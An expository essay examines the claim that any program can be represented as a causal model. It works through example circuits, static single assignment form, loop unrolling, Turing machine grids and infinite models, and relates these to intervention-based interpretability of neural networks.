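# Representing programs as causal models, and using them to interpret neural networks

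## What it means to represent a program as a causal model

A causal model is a list of variables with a rule for each variable that computes its value from the values of others. The model describes how a system behaves when nobody interferes with it and predicts what would happen if someone changed part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the 1920s and especially to the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright. Econometricians, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since contributed to it.

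In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) write, "Any program or algorithm can be represented as a causal model." For support they cite a short paper by Thomas Icard, *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017). They need the claim for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what procedure a trained neural network carries out. Researchers in that field often represent a hypothesis about the procedure as one causal model and the network as another, then check whether the two behave alike when they intervene on both. If some procedures had no causal model, researchers couldn't state them as hypotheses in this framework.

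### What an input-output function leaves out

A program is text that a machine can execute. An algorithm is the procedure that the text describes, and programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages. An input-output function pairs every possible input with an output but doesn't specify the steps between them. Long multiplication and looking up products in a printed table compute the same function for the inputs in the table.

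Millière and Buckner see a basic weakness in judging language models by their test scores, because mechanisms with little in common can produce the same score. A person may pass a test about other people's beliefs by reasoning about those beliefs, while a language model may pass it by having memorised phrases that go with the right answers. Icard makes the related point that a program determines more than its output for each input. It also determines what would happen if someone held some of its variables fixed while it ran, and the input-output function doesn't include that information.

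### A circuit that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, explain causal models with an example from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs stand in the same relation. If a diamond and a square are followed by a smiling face and a frowning face, the correct answer is yes, because the objects in each pair differ. If they are followed by two identical discs, the answer is no. Psychologists use the task to probe abstract thought because it requires judging a relation between relations. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, but pigeons so far have not. Children can do it from about age two, though only with some explicit symbolic help.

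A circuit with seven variables, each either 0 or 1, does the job. Four inputs stand for the objects, with A1 and A2 as the first pair and A3 and A4 as the second. The remaining three variables work as follows:

- B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and otherwise 0.
- B2 is 1 if A3 equals A4, and otherwise 0.
- C, the output, is 1 if B1 equals B2, and otherwise 0.

This is already a causal model, which is formally defined as a pair M = (**V**, F). **V** is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values, and F contains one function F_X for every variable X. The function F_X is the mechanism of X, and it determines the value of X from other variables. Inputs also have mechanisms, but these are constants. Geiger, Harding and Icard set them to 0 by default, and entering a different input means overwriting those constants.

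The parents of a variable are the variables on which its mechanism actually depends. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines this precisely. Y is a parent of X if all the variables other than Y can be fixed at some values **z** such that F_X(**z**, y) ≠ F_X(**z**, y′) for two values y and y′ of Y. For example, A4 is a parent of B2 because, with A3 at 0, switching A4 from 0 to 1 changes B2 from 1 to 0. A4 is not a parent of C because it influences C only through B2, so changing A4 has no effect on C once B2 is fixed.

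A solution assigns a value to every variable so that every mechanism is satisfied. A finite model has exactly one solution if no chain of parents leads back to its starting point. Finding that solution is the same as running the computation, which means reading the inputs, computing B1 and B2, and then computing C. A model with cycles can have several solutions or none. For example, if X and Y are binary and each copies the other, there are two solutions, one where both are 0 and one where both are 1. If X copies Y but Y takes the opposite value to X, there is no solution.

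Suppose the input is 1, 0, 1, 0. The two values in each pair differ, so B1 and B2 are both 0, and since B1 and B2 are equal, C is 1. We then force B2 to be 1 and run the circuit again.

| Variable | Mechanism | Ordinary run | Run with B2 forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | input | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| B1 | does A1 equal A2? | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | does A3 equal A4? | 0 | 1 |
| C | does B1 equal B2? | 1 | 0 |

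Forcing B2 is a hard intervention. It replaces the mechanism of B2 with the constant 1 and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. The output flips, which shows that the circuit would have output "no" if the second comparison had come out as "same".

Setting B2 to 1 by intervention disconnects it from its parents, so A3 and A4 keep their values and only C, which is downstream of B2, is affected. In ordinary algebra, B2 = 1 and the equation for B2 would together imply that A3 equals A4, so one of the inputs would have to change. The intervention instead creates a combination of values that no input can produce. The seven binary variables have 128 joint settings, of which the 16 possible inputs yield only 16, and interventions can reach the other 112.

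Interventions can also distinguish algorithms that compute the same function. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit that gives the same output as the original on all 16 inputs. Its variable D1 compares A1 with A2, as B1 does, but D2 computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies D2. Flipping B1 in the original circuit flips C for every input, whereas flipping D1 in the other circuit never changes C, because C depends only on D2, which does not depend on D1.

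### Known arithmetic, unknown algorithm

A neural network is already more or less a causal model. Each unit is a variable, and its mechanism is typically a weighted sum of the units in the previous layer, followed by a simple nonlinear step such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Anyone who has the weights has all the mechanisms, and can compute any solution and carry out any intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues accept that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about such a network. Researchers still lack a description that a person can follow. Millière and Buckner add that one could write a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function and still not be able to explain what it does in a particular case. The useful description lies somewhere between the weights and the input-output function, at what the vision scientist David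 Marr called the algorithmic level.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions like "what month is six months after August?" The researchers had the model's weights, so they knew which operations it performed, but they still had to find out what procedure those operations carried out. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle, and that small networks trained on clock-style addition compute with periodic functions. This suggested that Llama might start at August and move six steps around the circle. The paper found that Llama instead adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. Both procedures give the same answer, but they are different causal models because only the second has an intermediate variable that takes the value 14.

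Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, define a task as a function from inputs to outputs and treat each hypothesis about how to solve it as an algorithm. They represent every algorithm as a deterministic causal model without cycles. *Parasite Features* (November 2026) also treats both the network and the hypothesised algorithm as causal models. A theory of abstraction specifies when one model counts as a correct, simpler description of the other.

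In that scheme, the claim that algorithms have causal models is close to a stipulation. Geiger, Harding and Icard use the word "algorithm" more loosely. They leave the notion open-ended and give examples, including Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape), Python programs, pseudocode and neural networks. But they require a computational model to have a causal reading, which means there must be some way to divide it into variables and some account of what it is to intervene on them. For a Turing machine, the variables can be the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at a chosen symbol and prevents the machine from overwriting it. The mathematical theory of recursive functions, which characterises what is computable without describing any machine, does not count as a computational model in their sense.

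It is reasonable to require that a computational model have a causal reading. Programmers looking for a bug already ask which variable caused which, and Turing's original analysis was persuasive partly because it described a mechanism. But the requirement makes it true by definition that every computational model has a causal reading. The substantive question is how good a given program's causal model is, which depends on what the model has to get right.

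### Three readings of the claim

Millière and Buckner's sentence can bear at least three meanings, and each needs its own answer.

The weakest claim is that some causal model reproduces the program's runs. This means that when the model is given the same input as the program, its solution contains the values that the program computes. This claim, the run reading, covers only runs without interventions.

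Under the what-if reading, the model must also give the right result for every intervention on the program's steps. A model can satisfy the run reading without doing this. For example, an altered model of the pair-comparison circuit could leave B1 and B2 unchanged but compute C directly from the four inputs. It would get all seven variables right on all 16 inputs, so ordinary runs could not expose the mistake. But with B2 forced to 1 on the input 1, 0, 1, 0, it would give C the value 1, whereas the original circuit gives 0.

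Such questions have practical uses. Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan (2026), in *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation*, mention soft errors, in which something such as a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory without damaging the hardware. An engineer who wants to know whether the output would still be correct after a flip at a given step needs a model that remains accurate when something goes wrong.

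The what-if reading also requires deciding what it means to hold a variable fixed in a running program when later instructions might otherwise change it. Icard defines this in a paper about the meaning of English conditionals such as "if there had been another five students, they would all be prepared". The paper treats the program itself as the causal model and contrasts programs with systems of equations, which are the kind of causal model that the circuit illustrates and that interpretability researchers use. Citing Icard therefore does not by itself settle whether such equations can always stand in for the program.

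On the last reading, uniqueness, exactly one causal model gets all the what-if questions right, and it is *the* causal model of the program. Which model we get depends on which variables we choose. We could describe the circuit with B1 and B2 as separate variables, or as one variable with four values. In a longer program, the variables could be the names in the source code, the cells of memory, or the contents of each cell at each moment. Anyone who holds the uniqueness reading has to explain why one of these choices is correct and the others are not.

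Interpretability research needs at least the what-if reading. Its central method compares a network with an algorithm by intervening on both, and the comparison is of little use if the causal model of the algorithm wrongly predicts the effects of intervening on the algorithm. Uniqueness becomes important when researchers claim that the network runs a particular program, because if a program has several causal models, the network might match one but not another.

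## Turning a program without loops into equations

Take a short program with two inputs, a and b, in which all values are whole numbers:

```
x = a + b
if x > 10 then y = x − 10, else y = x
x = 2y
```

A computer can run these lines in order, but they don't work as a set of equations. In a causal model each variable has one mechanism, and these lines give x two, a + b and 2y. If we keep only the second, because it gives x its final value, then x depends on y and y depends on x. That model has two solutions, x = 20 with y = 10 and x = 0 with y = 0, and neither depends on the inputs.

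The problem is that the name x stands for two quantities, one before the last line runs and one after. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, also have to distinguish such quantities, and compiler researchers developed a method for this that provides most of what a causal model requires.

### The translation

A program is in static single assignment form when each variable is assigned at exactly one place in its text. *Efficiently Computing Static Single Assignment Form and the Control Dependence Graph* (Cytron, Ferrante and colleagues, 1991) gave a fast way to convert programs to this form. In its simplest example, a program sets V to 4, uses it, sets V to 6 and uses it again. The converted program sets V1 to 4 and V2 to 6, so the first use of V becomes V1 and the second becomes V2. A variable's name then always refers to the value written at one particular assignment,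 as *Labyrinth* (2018), a paper on running programs in parallel, explains.

The whole translation takes five steps:

1. Choose the variables. Here they are the inputs, every value that a line assigns, and the outcome of the test x > 10. The program computes that outcome without naming it, so we call it p.
2. Give every assignment a new name. The first x becomes x1 and the last becomes x2, and the two assignments to y become y1 and y2.
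3. Turn each assignment into a mechanism. The right-hand side of x1 = a + b is a function of a and b, and that function is the mechanism of x1.
4. Where two branches meet, add a variable whose mechanism selects one of two values.
5. Replace each procedure call with a copy of the procedure's own steps, or keep the call as a single variable.

Branches need slightly more than static single assignment form provides. At the point where the branches meet, Cytron and colleagues write y3 = φ(y1, y2), and φ picks the value from whichever branch the program has just left. φ isn't yet a mechanism, because its arguments don't determine its value. With y1 = 2 and y2 = 12, it could return either number, depending on which branch ran. A later variant called gated single assignment adds the branch condition p as an argument, giving y3 = γ(p, y1, y2). *Horn Clauses as an Intermediate Representation for Program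 Analysis and Transformation* (2015) describes γ as "in essence an if-then-else function".

Nested tests work the same way with a longer condition. *Idempotent Slices with Applications to Code-Size Reduction* (De Azevedo, de Sa and colleagues, 2026) has an example with three tests, p0, p1 and p2, and four routes to the meeting point. One value arrives if p0 and p1 succeed, or if p0 succeeds, p1 fails and p2 succeeds. The condition for selecting that value is therefore "p0, and either p1 or p2".

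For a program this small, we can fold y1, y2 and y3 into one variable y, which equals x1 − 10 if p is true and x1 otherwise. With separate variables, the solution also includes a value for the branch that the program didn't take. This is harmless here, but it causes a problem if a program computes 10/x only after checking that x isn't 0. The mechanism for the division has no value when x is 0, so the modeller must either add a special value for "undefined" or fold the branches together.

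The finished model has six variables. The table shows an ordinary run with a = 7 and b = 5, followed by two hard interventions on the same inputs.

| Variable | Mechanism | Ordinary run | x1 forced to 8 | p forced to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | input | 7, 5 | 7, 5 | 7, 5 |
| x1 | a + b | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| p | is x1 > 10? | true | false | false |
| y | x1 − 10 if p is true, otherwise x1 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
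| x2 | 2y | 4 | 16 | 24 |

No input produces the values in the last column, because p is always true when x1 is 12. An ordinary run can end in 24 only when a + b is 22, and then p is true.

Sutter and colleagues give pseudo-code for running such a model. The code visits causes before their effects and sets each variable to its forced value if there is one, or otherwise to the value its mechanism computes. After the renaming, a program without loops is already in a suitable order, since each line uses only names that earlier lines have assigned. The model therefore has no cycles and exactly one solution. Computing the variables in this order gives each one the value that the program would give it, so the run reading holds for every program without loops.

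The equations can also be used to answer what-if questions, as long as an intervention means replacing one assignment. Forcing x1 to 8 in the model has the same effect as changing the line x1 = a + b to x1 = 8 and running the renamed program. Holding the original x at 8 is ambiguous, because it could mean fixing x1, x2 or both. Loops need further treatment because a line inside a loop assigns to the same name each time it runs.

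### Procedure calls and reusable models

A procedure can change variables that its call doesn't mention. If f(u) also increases a counter k, the model must list k as both an input and a result: (r1, k2) = f(u1, k1). Cytron and colleagues use such lists to make hidden effects explicit. Assigning to one entry of an array produces a new version of the whole array, so the simplest choice is to treat the array as one variable whose mechanism copies the old version and changes one entry.

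The modeller can then expand the call or keep it whole. Expanding it copies the procedure's steps into the model with new names for each call, so that the modeller can intervene inside a single call without intervening on the others. Keeping it whole hides those steps and leaves a single mechanism from the listed inputs to the result.

De Azevedo and colleagues have a test for which pieces of a program can each serve as a single mechanism without further work. They call a piece idempotent if running it repeatedly on the same inputs always gives the same values and has no other observable effect. In practice, their software excludes instructions that write to memory, call functions or may raise an error, as division can, along with reads from memory that might have changed. They use the test to shrink compiled programs by merging duplicate pieces, but a piece that passes is also a function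 from inputs to a value, as a mechanism must be.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, proposes the reverse, writing causal models as programs. In his invented language, a model is a list of named values, each defined once. One example has x = 4, constant = 3, linear = 2x + constant and result = x² + linear, which makes linear 11 and result 27. The do() operator copies the model and overrides some of its values. Setting x to 2 gives a result of 11, and setting linear to 0 while x stays at 4 gives 16. The language has no designated inputs. Calling a procedure and intervening on a model are the same operation, since both take a template and override some of its values.

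The proposal is mainly about reusing models. Wentworth builds an exclusive-or gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, from four copies of a simpler gate. He then builds a one-digit adder from such gates, and a 32-bit adder from 32 one-digit adders. Models can also call themselves recursively, and their values can be random. But the proposal assumes much of what it would need to show to establish that ordinary programs have causal models. Its language doesn't allow assigning a variable twice, so its users have already done the renaming that the translation requires.

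*Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (Witty, Lew and colleagues, 2019) treats interventions more generally, as edits to a program's source code. An edit can fix a variable, shift the average of a random variable, or rescale its spread. The paper combines the last two to model a student who takes a test. The student's skill may improve, and their belief about it becomes less noisy.

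### One function, several models

The sum of three whole numbers doesn't depend on which two we add first. One program computes s = a + b and outputs s + c. Another computes t = b + c and outputs a + t. Both output 6 when a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, and they agree on every other input.

If we force the intermediate sum to 10, the first program outputs 10 + 3 = 13 and the second outputs 1 + 10 = 11. Renaming the variables doesn't remove the difference, because the output depends only on c once s is fixed, but only on a once t is fixed. As with the two pair-comparison circuits, we can tell the two algorithms apart only by intervening.

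*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces its method with this same example, using a network that adds three numbers. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. They wrote one causal model for each pair that the network might add first. The model that starts with the first two numbers fitted best, though only partially in the middle layers. They suggest the likely reason is that GPT-2 has access to the first number, but not the third, while it processes the second.

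Three candidates were enough for a useful comparison, but Pîslar and colleagues point out that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, because one can always add useless steps. For example, a program could compute a + b, then add 1 and subtract 1 before continuing.

Some models of the same function differ only in how many intermediate steps they represent as variables. For the pair-comparison task, Sutter and colleagues use both the circuit with B1 and B2 and an algorithm that keeps only B1 and computes the rest in the output's mechanism. Forcing B1 to a given value has the same effect in both, so a network that matches the more detailed algorithm also passes any test of the sparser one.

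### How fine the variables should be

The three-line program can be modeled causally at several levels of detail. At the finest useful level, the variables are the contents of registers and memory cells after each machine instruction. This level suits questions about hardware faults. For example, a soft error that flips one bit could change x1 from 12 (1100 in binary) to 8 (1000).

The result then depends on when the bit flips. Suppose the machine reads x1 from memory once for the test and again for the subtraction. If the bit flips between the two reads, the test has already returned true, so y is 8 − 10 = −2 and the program outputs −4. In the model built from source lines, forcing x1 to 8 affects both the test and the subtraction, and the output is 16. To reproduce −4 in that model, one has to know to force p to true as well.

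Machine-level models are large and lose the programmer's names. They also depend on the compiler, which may remove steps that the source contains. Cytron and colleagues give an example in which V is 4 on one branch and 6 on the other, but the second branch exits early if Q is true. If the compiler can determine that Q is always true, then V must be 4 wherever the program continues, and the compiler can write 4 there directly. We can ask what would happen in the source program if V were 7 at that point, but the compiled program may have no V left to change.

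A model built from source lines keeps the names that programmers reason with, but it loses the timing of reads and writes and any partial results that have no name. In r = x² + z, for example, x² becomes a variable only if the modeller names it.

If we use whole procedures as variables, our program becomes a single mechanism that computes x2 from a and b. We can then no longer ask about p or y, and the two ways of adding three numbers have the same model. In a larger program, we may want to leave out this kind of detail. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues model bubble sort, which sorts a list by passing over it repeatedly and swapping neighbours that are out of order. They drop the variables inside each pass for readers who don't care how a single pass works. A theory of abstraction has to specify the conditions under which the remaining variables still form an accurate model.

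The claim that a program has only one true causal model is therefore hard to defend, even for three lines of code. Choosing the finest-grained model doesn't settle which model is the true one, because that model describes the compiled program, and two compilers can produce different compiled programs from the same source.

### Dependence analysis and debugging

Software engineers drew arrows between the parts of programs long before anyone tried to interpret language models. A program dependence graph has an arrow wherever one statement uses a value that another assigned, and wherever a test decides whether a statement runs. A program slice collects the statements that may affect a chosen point. In our program, the slice for y contains the first two lines. Once γ functions replace the branches, a test is another argument of a mechanism, so de Azevedo and colleagues can read both kinds of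 arrow directly from the instructions.

These graphs resemble causal models but usually contain too many arrows. In a causal model, a variable has arrows only from its direct causes, called its parents. Suppose one branch of an if statement sets y to x + x and the other sets it to 2x. The graph has an arrow from the test to y, even though forcing the test to be true or false never changes y.

No general method can remove all the surplus arrows, even when the program has no loops. In the line "if q = 0 then y = p, else y = 0", where q is a polynomial in several whole-number inputs, p is a direct cause of y exactly when q = 0 has a whole-number solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial. Real machines store numbers of limited size, so trying every value is possible in principle, but it is rarely practical. An analysis that must not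 miss a dependence therefore has to include any it cannot rule out.

Lee, Binkley and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal program dependence analysis* that a perfectly accurate dependence graph could in theory serve as a program's causal structure. In practice, they say, static analysis, which examines code without running it, reports many dependences that don't exist. Pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses, make the analysis less accurate because it often can't tell which variable a pointer refers to.

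Static analysis also treats all dependences alike. Lee and colleagues compare `b = a + 42`, where every change to `a` changes `b`, with `b = (a == 42)`, where most changes to `a` leave `b` the same. Static analysis reports a dependence in both cases. Their tool overwrites one value while the program runs and compares the other values with those from an unmodified run. It repeats this many times to estimate how likely a change in one place is to cause a change in another. The estimates depend on the test inputs and on the replacement values, which the tool mostly draws from a range close to the values it has already seen.

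If changing a changes b, then b depends on a. If b stays the same, it may still depend on a, because other values of a might change it. For example, if a is 7 and b would change only if a were 42, one could try thousands of other values without seeing an effect. Static analysis is more useful for ruling out dependences, if it is correct. De Azevedo and colleagues found that an earlier slicing algorithm could miss a relevant test, although the pattern that caused this appeared only once in 2,007 programs.

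Debugging usually starts from the narrower question of why one particular run failed. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) counts any aspect of a run, including the input, the program's state and the code, as a cause of the failure if changing it makes the failure disappear. Zeller built a tool on this idea and tried it on a version of the GNU C compiler that crashed on a short program. The tool narrowed the search by deleting parts of the short program and checking whether the compiler still crashed. After 21 tests, which took about two seconds, it had isolated the characters "+1.0" as a cause of the crash.

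Those characters caused the crash, but the mistake was in the compiler, which should be able to handle an addition. To see what happened inside the compiler, Zeller stopped a failing run and a successful run at the same place, copied values from the failing run into the successful one, and let the successful run continue. If it then crashed in the same way, the copied values were enough to cause the failure.

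Copying raw variables didn't always work. In an illustration with four differing variables, two numbers could be copied together without harm, but copying a pointer immediately crashed the compiler in an unrelated way, because an address from one run means little in another. Zeller therefore described the program's state as a graph of values and the links between them, so the tool could insert an item into a list without copying its address. The tool then traced the chain from the "+1.0" to an addition operator in the compiler's internal representation of the program, then to a cycle in what should have been a tree, and finally to the crash. Zeller could trace the failure without a causal model of the whole compiler, because the method needed only a repeatable test and a way to change the program's state.

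## Loops, recursion and unlimited memory

Renaming gives each line of a program its own variable, but a line inside a loop needs a new one every time it runs. The following program adds up the whole numbers from n down to 1:

```
s = 0
while n > 0:
    s = s + n
    n = n − 1
```

As an equation, n = n − 1 has no solution. Unrolling avoids the problem by giving s and n a separate copy for every step. The input is n(0), and s(0) is 0. If n(t) is greater than 0, then s(t + 1) = s(t) + n(t) and n(t + 1) = n(t) − 1. Otherwise both values carry over unchanged. With an input of 3, s takes the values 0, 3, 5 and 6, and then stays at 6. Every arrow runs from one step to the next, so the unrolled graph has no cycles.

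If the input never exceeds 3, copies for steps 0 to 3 cover every ordinary run but not every intervention. Suppose we force n to 4 at step 2, when s is 5. The program then adds 4, 3, 2 and 1, and ends with 15 at step 6. A model can therefore be long enough for the run reading but too short for the what-if reading. If the input can be any whole number, no finite number of copies covers even all the ordinary runs, so the model needs infinitely many variables.

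These variables don't have to be listed individually, because the mechanisms are the same at every step. Gladyshev and colleagues write one equation per variable, giving its next value in terms of previous values. An equation can also allow several possible next values, so the approach can model machines with a choice of moves.

Practical conversions sometimes keep loops intact. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) uses a written prompt to convert short Python programs for school mathematics problems into causal models. The instructions in the prompt are to rewrite loops explicitly "where possible" and otherwise preserve them. If a loop stays inside a mechanism, one can still ask what would happen if the loop's result were different, but not if a particular pass, such as the third, had gone differently.

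### One variable per cell and step

The general construction uses Turing machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with a finite number of states and an endless tape of cells, each blank or containing one symbol. Its head reads one cell at a time. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head completely determine which symbol it writes, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and which state it enters next.

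The causal model has a variable X(t, i) for each cell i at each step t. Its value is the symbol in the cell and, if the head is there, the machine's state. In an example from Wolfram Science, a machine has two symbols and three states, so a cell can take eight values, two without the head and six with it.

The head moves only one cell per step, so X(t + 1, i) depends on just three variables, which are cells i − 1, i and i + 1 at step t. The mechanism is the same everywhere on the grid:

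- If the head was on cell i, the cell now contains the symbol that the head wrote.
- If the head was on a neighbouring cell and moved to cell i, the cell keeps its symbol and gains the head in its new state.
- Otherwise the cell stays as it was.

One example is a small machine that adds 1 to a binary number. It starts on the last digit in the state "carry". In that state, it changes a 1 to 0, moves left and stays in "carry". It changes a 0 or a blank to 1, moves left and enters the state "halt", after which nothing changes. The table shows it adding 1 to 011, the binary form of 3.

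| Step | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | blank | blank | 0 | 1 | 1, carry |
| 1 | blank | blank | 0 | 1, carry | 0 |
| 2 | blank | blank | 0, carry | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | blank | blank, halt | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | blank | blank, halt | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On input 011, the machine ends with 100, or 4. If we force cell 3 to be 1 at step 1, the machine has to carry once more and ends with 1000, or 8, although the input is still 011. Intervening on one variable sets a cell at one step only. To hold the cell at a symbol for the whole run, we would have to intervene on its entire column.

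Lecturers in complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, teach this grid for another purpose. The University of Washington's *Lecture 25* gives logical formulas for each cell and copies one small circuit across the whole grid. Umans's *A P-Complete Problem* uses the same grid to show that any problem a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time reduces to evaluating a circuit. Both assume a known limit on the number of steps. A machine limited to T steps can reach at most about T tape cells, so its circuit needs roughly T² copies of the small one. Without a limit, the grid has infinitely many rows and columns.

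Neither lecture deals with interventions, which can put a second head on the tape. If both heads then move to the same cell in different states, the rules above give that cell two values. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, notes that restrictions on the starting state and the transition rules ensure that only one cell has the head. An intervention bypasses both restrictions, so the modeller has to add a rule for a situation that never arises in the original machine.

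To explain when a physical system carries out a computation, Chalmers describes a machine's state as a list of parts, with a rule that gives each part's next value. He suggests that a tape of 10^200 cells would be enough for any simulation in cognitive science or AI, so the infinite case matters mainly in theory. He also notes that we can count writing a symbol and moving the head as one transition or two, and thinks that little depends on the choice. That seems right for his purposes, but we can intervene between the two steps only if they are separate transitions. The uniqueness reading therefore has the same problem with Turing machines as it had with three lines of source code.

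Every program has an equivalent Turing machine, and the grid is a causal model of that machine. This doesn't prove that the program itself has a causal model, because the two may share only their outputs. The value of s could be spread over many cells and move along the tape during the run, so it may be unclear which cells to change to find out what would happen if s were 7. It is better to unroll the program itself and add a variable for the line that runs next. Each step then has its own copy of every program variable, and the copies at one step determine the copies at the next.

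### Bubble sort on lists of any length

Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort to show that their theory can handle infinite models. Their model has one row for the input list and one for the result of each pass. Because it sorts lists of any length, it has infinitely many rows, each with infinitely many positions. A list of three items leaves most positions unused, and these take the special value ⊥, which works much like a blank cell on a Turing machine's tape.

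The mechanisms printed in the paper disagree about which way a comparison goes, and they lose the last item of the list. A corrected version is short. During a pass, the program carries along the largest item it has met so far. Let X(i) be item i in one row, C(i) the carried value at that position, and X′(i) item i in the next row. Then:

- C(1) = X(1), and for later positions C(i) = max(C(i − 1), X(i)).
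- X′(i) = min(C(i), X(i + 1)), except that the last item of the new row is the final carried value.
- If X(i) is ⊥, then C(i) and X′(i) are also ⊥.

An item is the last one if the next position contains ⊥, so the same mechanisms work for lists of any length. The table shows a pass over (3, 1, 2), then what happens if we intervene on its result.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 onwards |
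|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, the input | 3 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ |
| Carried value | 3 | 3 | 3 | ⊥ |
| Row 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |
| Row 2 with its first item forced to 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | ⊥ |
| Carried value | 5 | 5 | 5 | ⊥ |
| Row 3 after the intervention | 2 | 3 | 5 | ⊥ |

Without the intervention, row 3 would be (1, 2, 3) again. The output isn't always in the same row of this model, because some lists need more passes than others. The output is the first list that the next row repeats.

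### Merging the passes

Someone who only wants to know the final order can merge all the passes. Each position then has a single variable after the input, and its value is that position's whole history. If the input is (3, 2, 1), the rows after it are (2, 1, 3), (1, 2, 3), (1, 2, 3) and so on. The history of position 1 is 2, 1, 1, 1, …, and the history of position 2 is 1, 2, 2, 2, ….

These two histories depend on each other. In the second pass, position 1 gets its 1 from position 2, and position 2 gets its 2 from position 1. The merged model therefore has a cycle, although every arrow between rows in the unrolled model ran from an earlier row to a later one. Geiger and colleagues note that such simplifications generally create cycles, even when the original model has none.

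Every history in this model eventually stops changing, so we can replace it with its final value. The result is an equilibrium, which here means a list that another pass would leave unchanged, and only sorted lists have this property.

Both (1, 2, 3) and (4, 4, 9) satisfy the equilibrium condition, so it doesn't determine which sorted list we get. Geiger and colleagues therefore keep the input as a separate set of variables, and the final mechanisms map the unsorted list to the sorted one.

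Merging also removes what-if questions about individual passes, which we can ask only in the unrolled model. There, we could force the first item to 5 after one pass and let later passes move it. The equilibrium equations have only one variable for that position, so forcing it to 5 holds it there through every pass. The list (5, 7, 9) then satisfies the remaining equations, whatever the original input was.

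### Programs that never halt

Bubble sort always reaches an equilibrium, but other loops may not. Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and repeats x = 1 − x forever. Its unrolled model has exactly one solution, in which x alternates between 0 and 1. An equilibrium would have to satisfy x = 1 − x, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

In the binary adder, the state "halt" shows which row contains the answer. A program that never halts still has a solution after unrolling, but no row of that solution is marked as the final output. We can still compute any row in finite time by starting from the first and applying the mechanisms, which is enough to answer what-if questions about that step.

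John Wentworth considers it an advantage that causal diagrams can represent computations that never end, since one may want to know what a processor is doing in the middle of an infinite loop. Some computations are also meant to run forever, such as Turing's first example, a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately.

We could add a variable for the final output and give it the value ⊥ if the machine never halts. Its mechanism would be a well-defined function of the infinite grid. But no program could compute that function for every machine, because such a program would decide which machines halt, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. Running the computation fills in the grid row by row but may never determine the value of this variable.

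### Why the first step matters

A finite model without cycles always has exactly one solution. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) shows that this isn't always true of infinite models. Its example is an infinite sequence of binary variables, X1, X2, X3 and so on, in which each variable copies the next. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, yet there are two solutions, one where every variable is 0 and one where every variable is 1. With more complicated mechanisms, the solutions can be extremely difficult to work out.

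Every variable in this example's chain depends on another, so we can trace the causes of X1 back forever. Peters and Halpern note that a model has exactly one solution if it contains no such infinite backward chain, a condition mathematicians call well-foundedness.

An unrolled program meets this condition because it has a first step. Each variable at step t depends only on variables at step t − 1, so following the dependences back leads to the starting values after t links. The starting values determine step 1, step 1 determines step 2, and so on, so each step has only one possible set of values. This also holds under hard interventions, because they never add a dependence.

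Recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, can produce a chain without a beginning if we draw the model carelessly. Wentworth's main example appears to be the factorial function, where f(n) is 1 if n is 0, and otherwise n × f(n − 1). He represents each call as a copy of the same small circuit, which tests whether n is 0, passes n − 1 to the next copy and multiplies the result by n. The whole diagram is an infinite row of copies, but we can specify it by describing one copy and its connection to the next.

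Wentworth asks what f(5) would return if f(3) were 11. The copy for f(4) would multiply 11 by 4 to get 44, and f(5) would be 220 instead of 120. In an ordinary run, f(5) depends on only six copies, because the copy where n is 0 returns 1 without using any copies beyond it.

That last copy is essential, because each call's result in this diagram depends on the result of the next call, the same direction of dependence as in Peters and Halpern's example. Suppose we define g(n) as g(n + 1), with no case in which the calls stop. The equations have one solution in which every call returns 0 and another in which every call returns 1, but neither describes the program, which never returns a value.

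There are two ways to fix this. The first is to unroll the program by steps instead of calls. A computer running a recursive procedure keeps a list of unfinished calls and changes it at definite steps, so the model has a beginning. For g, the list keeps growing. The second is to keep Wentworth's diagram and assign the value "undefined" to any result that no finite amount of computation can determine. This fits his suggestion to treat the diagram as something a computer evaluates lazily, working out a value only when another part needs it.

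Peters and Halpern are mainly interested in systems that change continuously, such as the temperature of a room. Between any two moments there is another, so the dependences in these systems are never well-founded. A modeller could divide time into short steps, but would have to choose the step length and check that the results don't depend on it. Programs already run in steps, which makes them easier to model in this respect.

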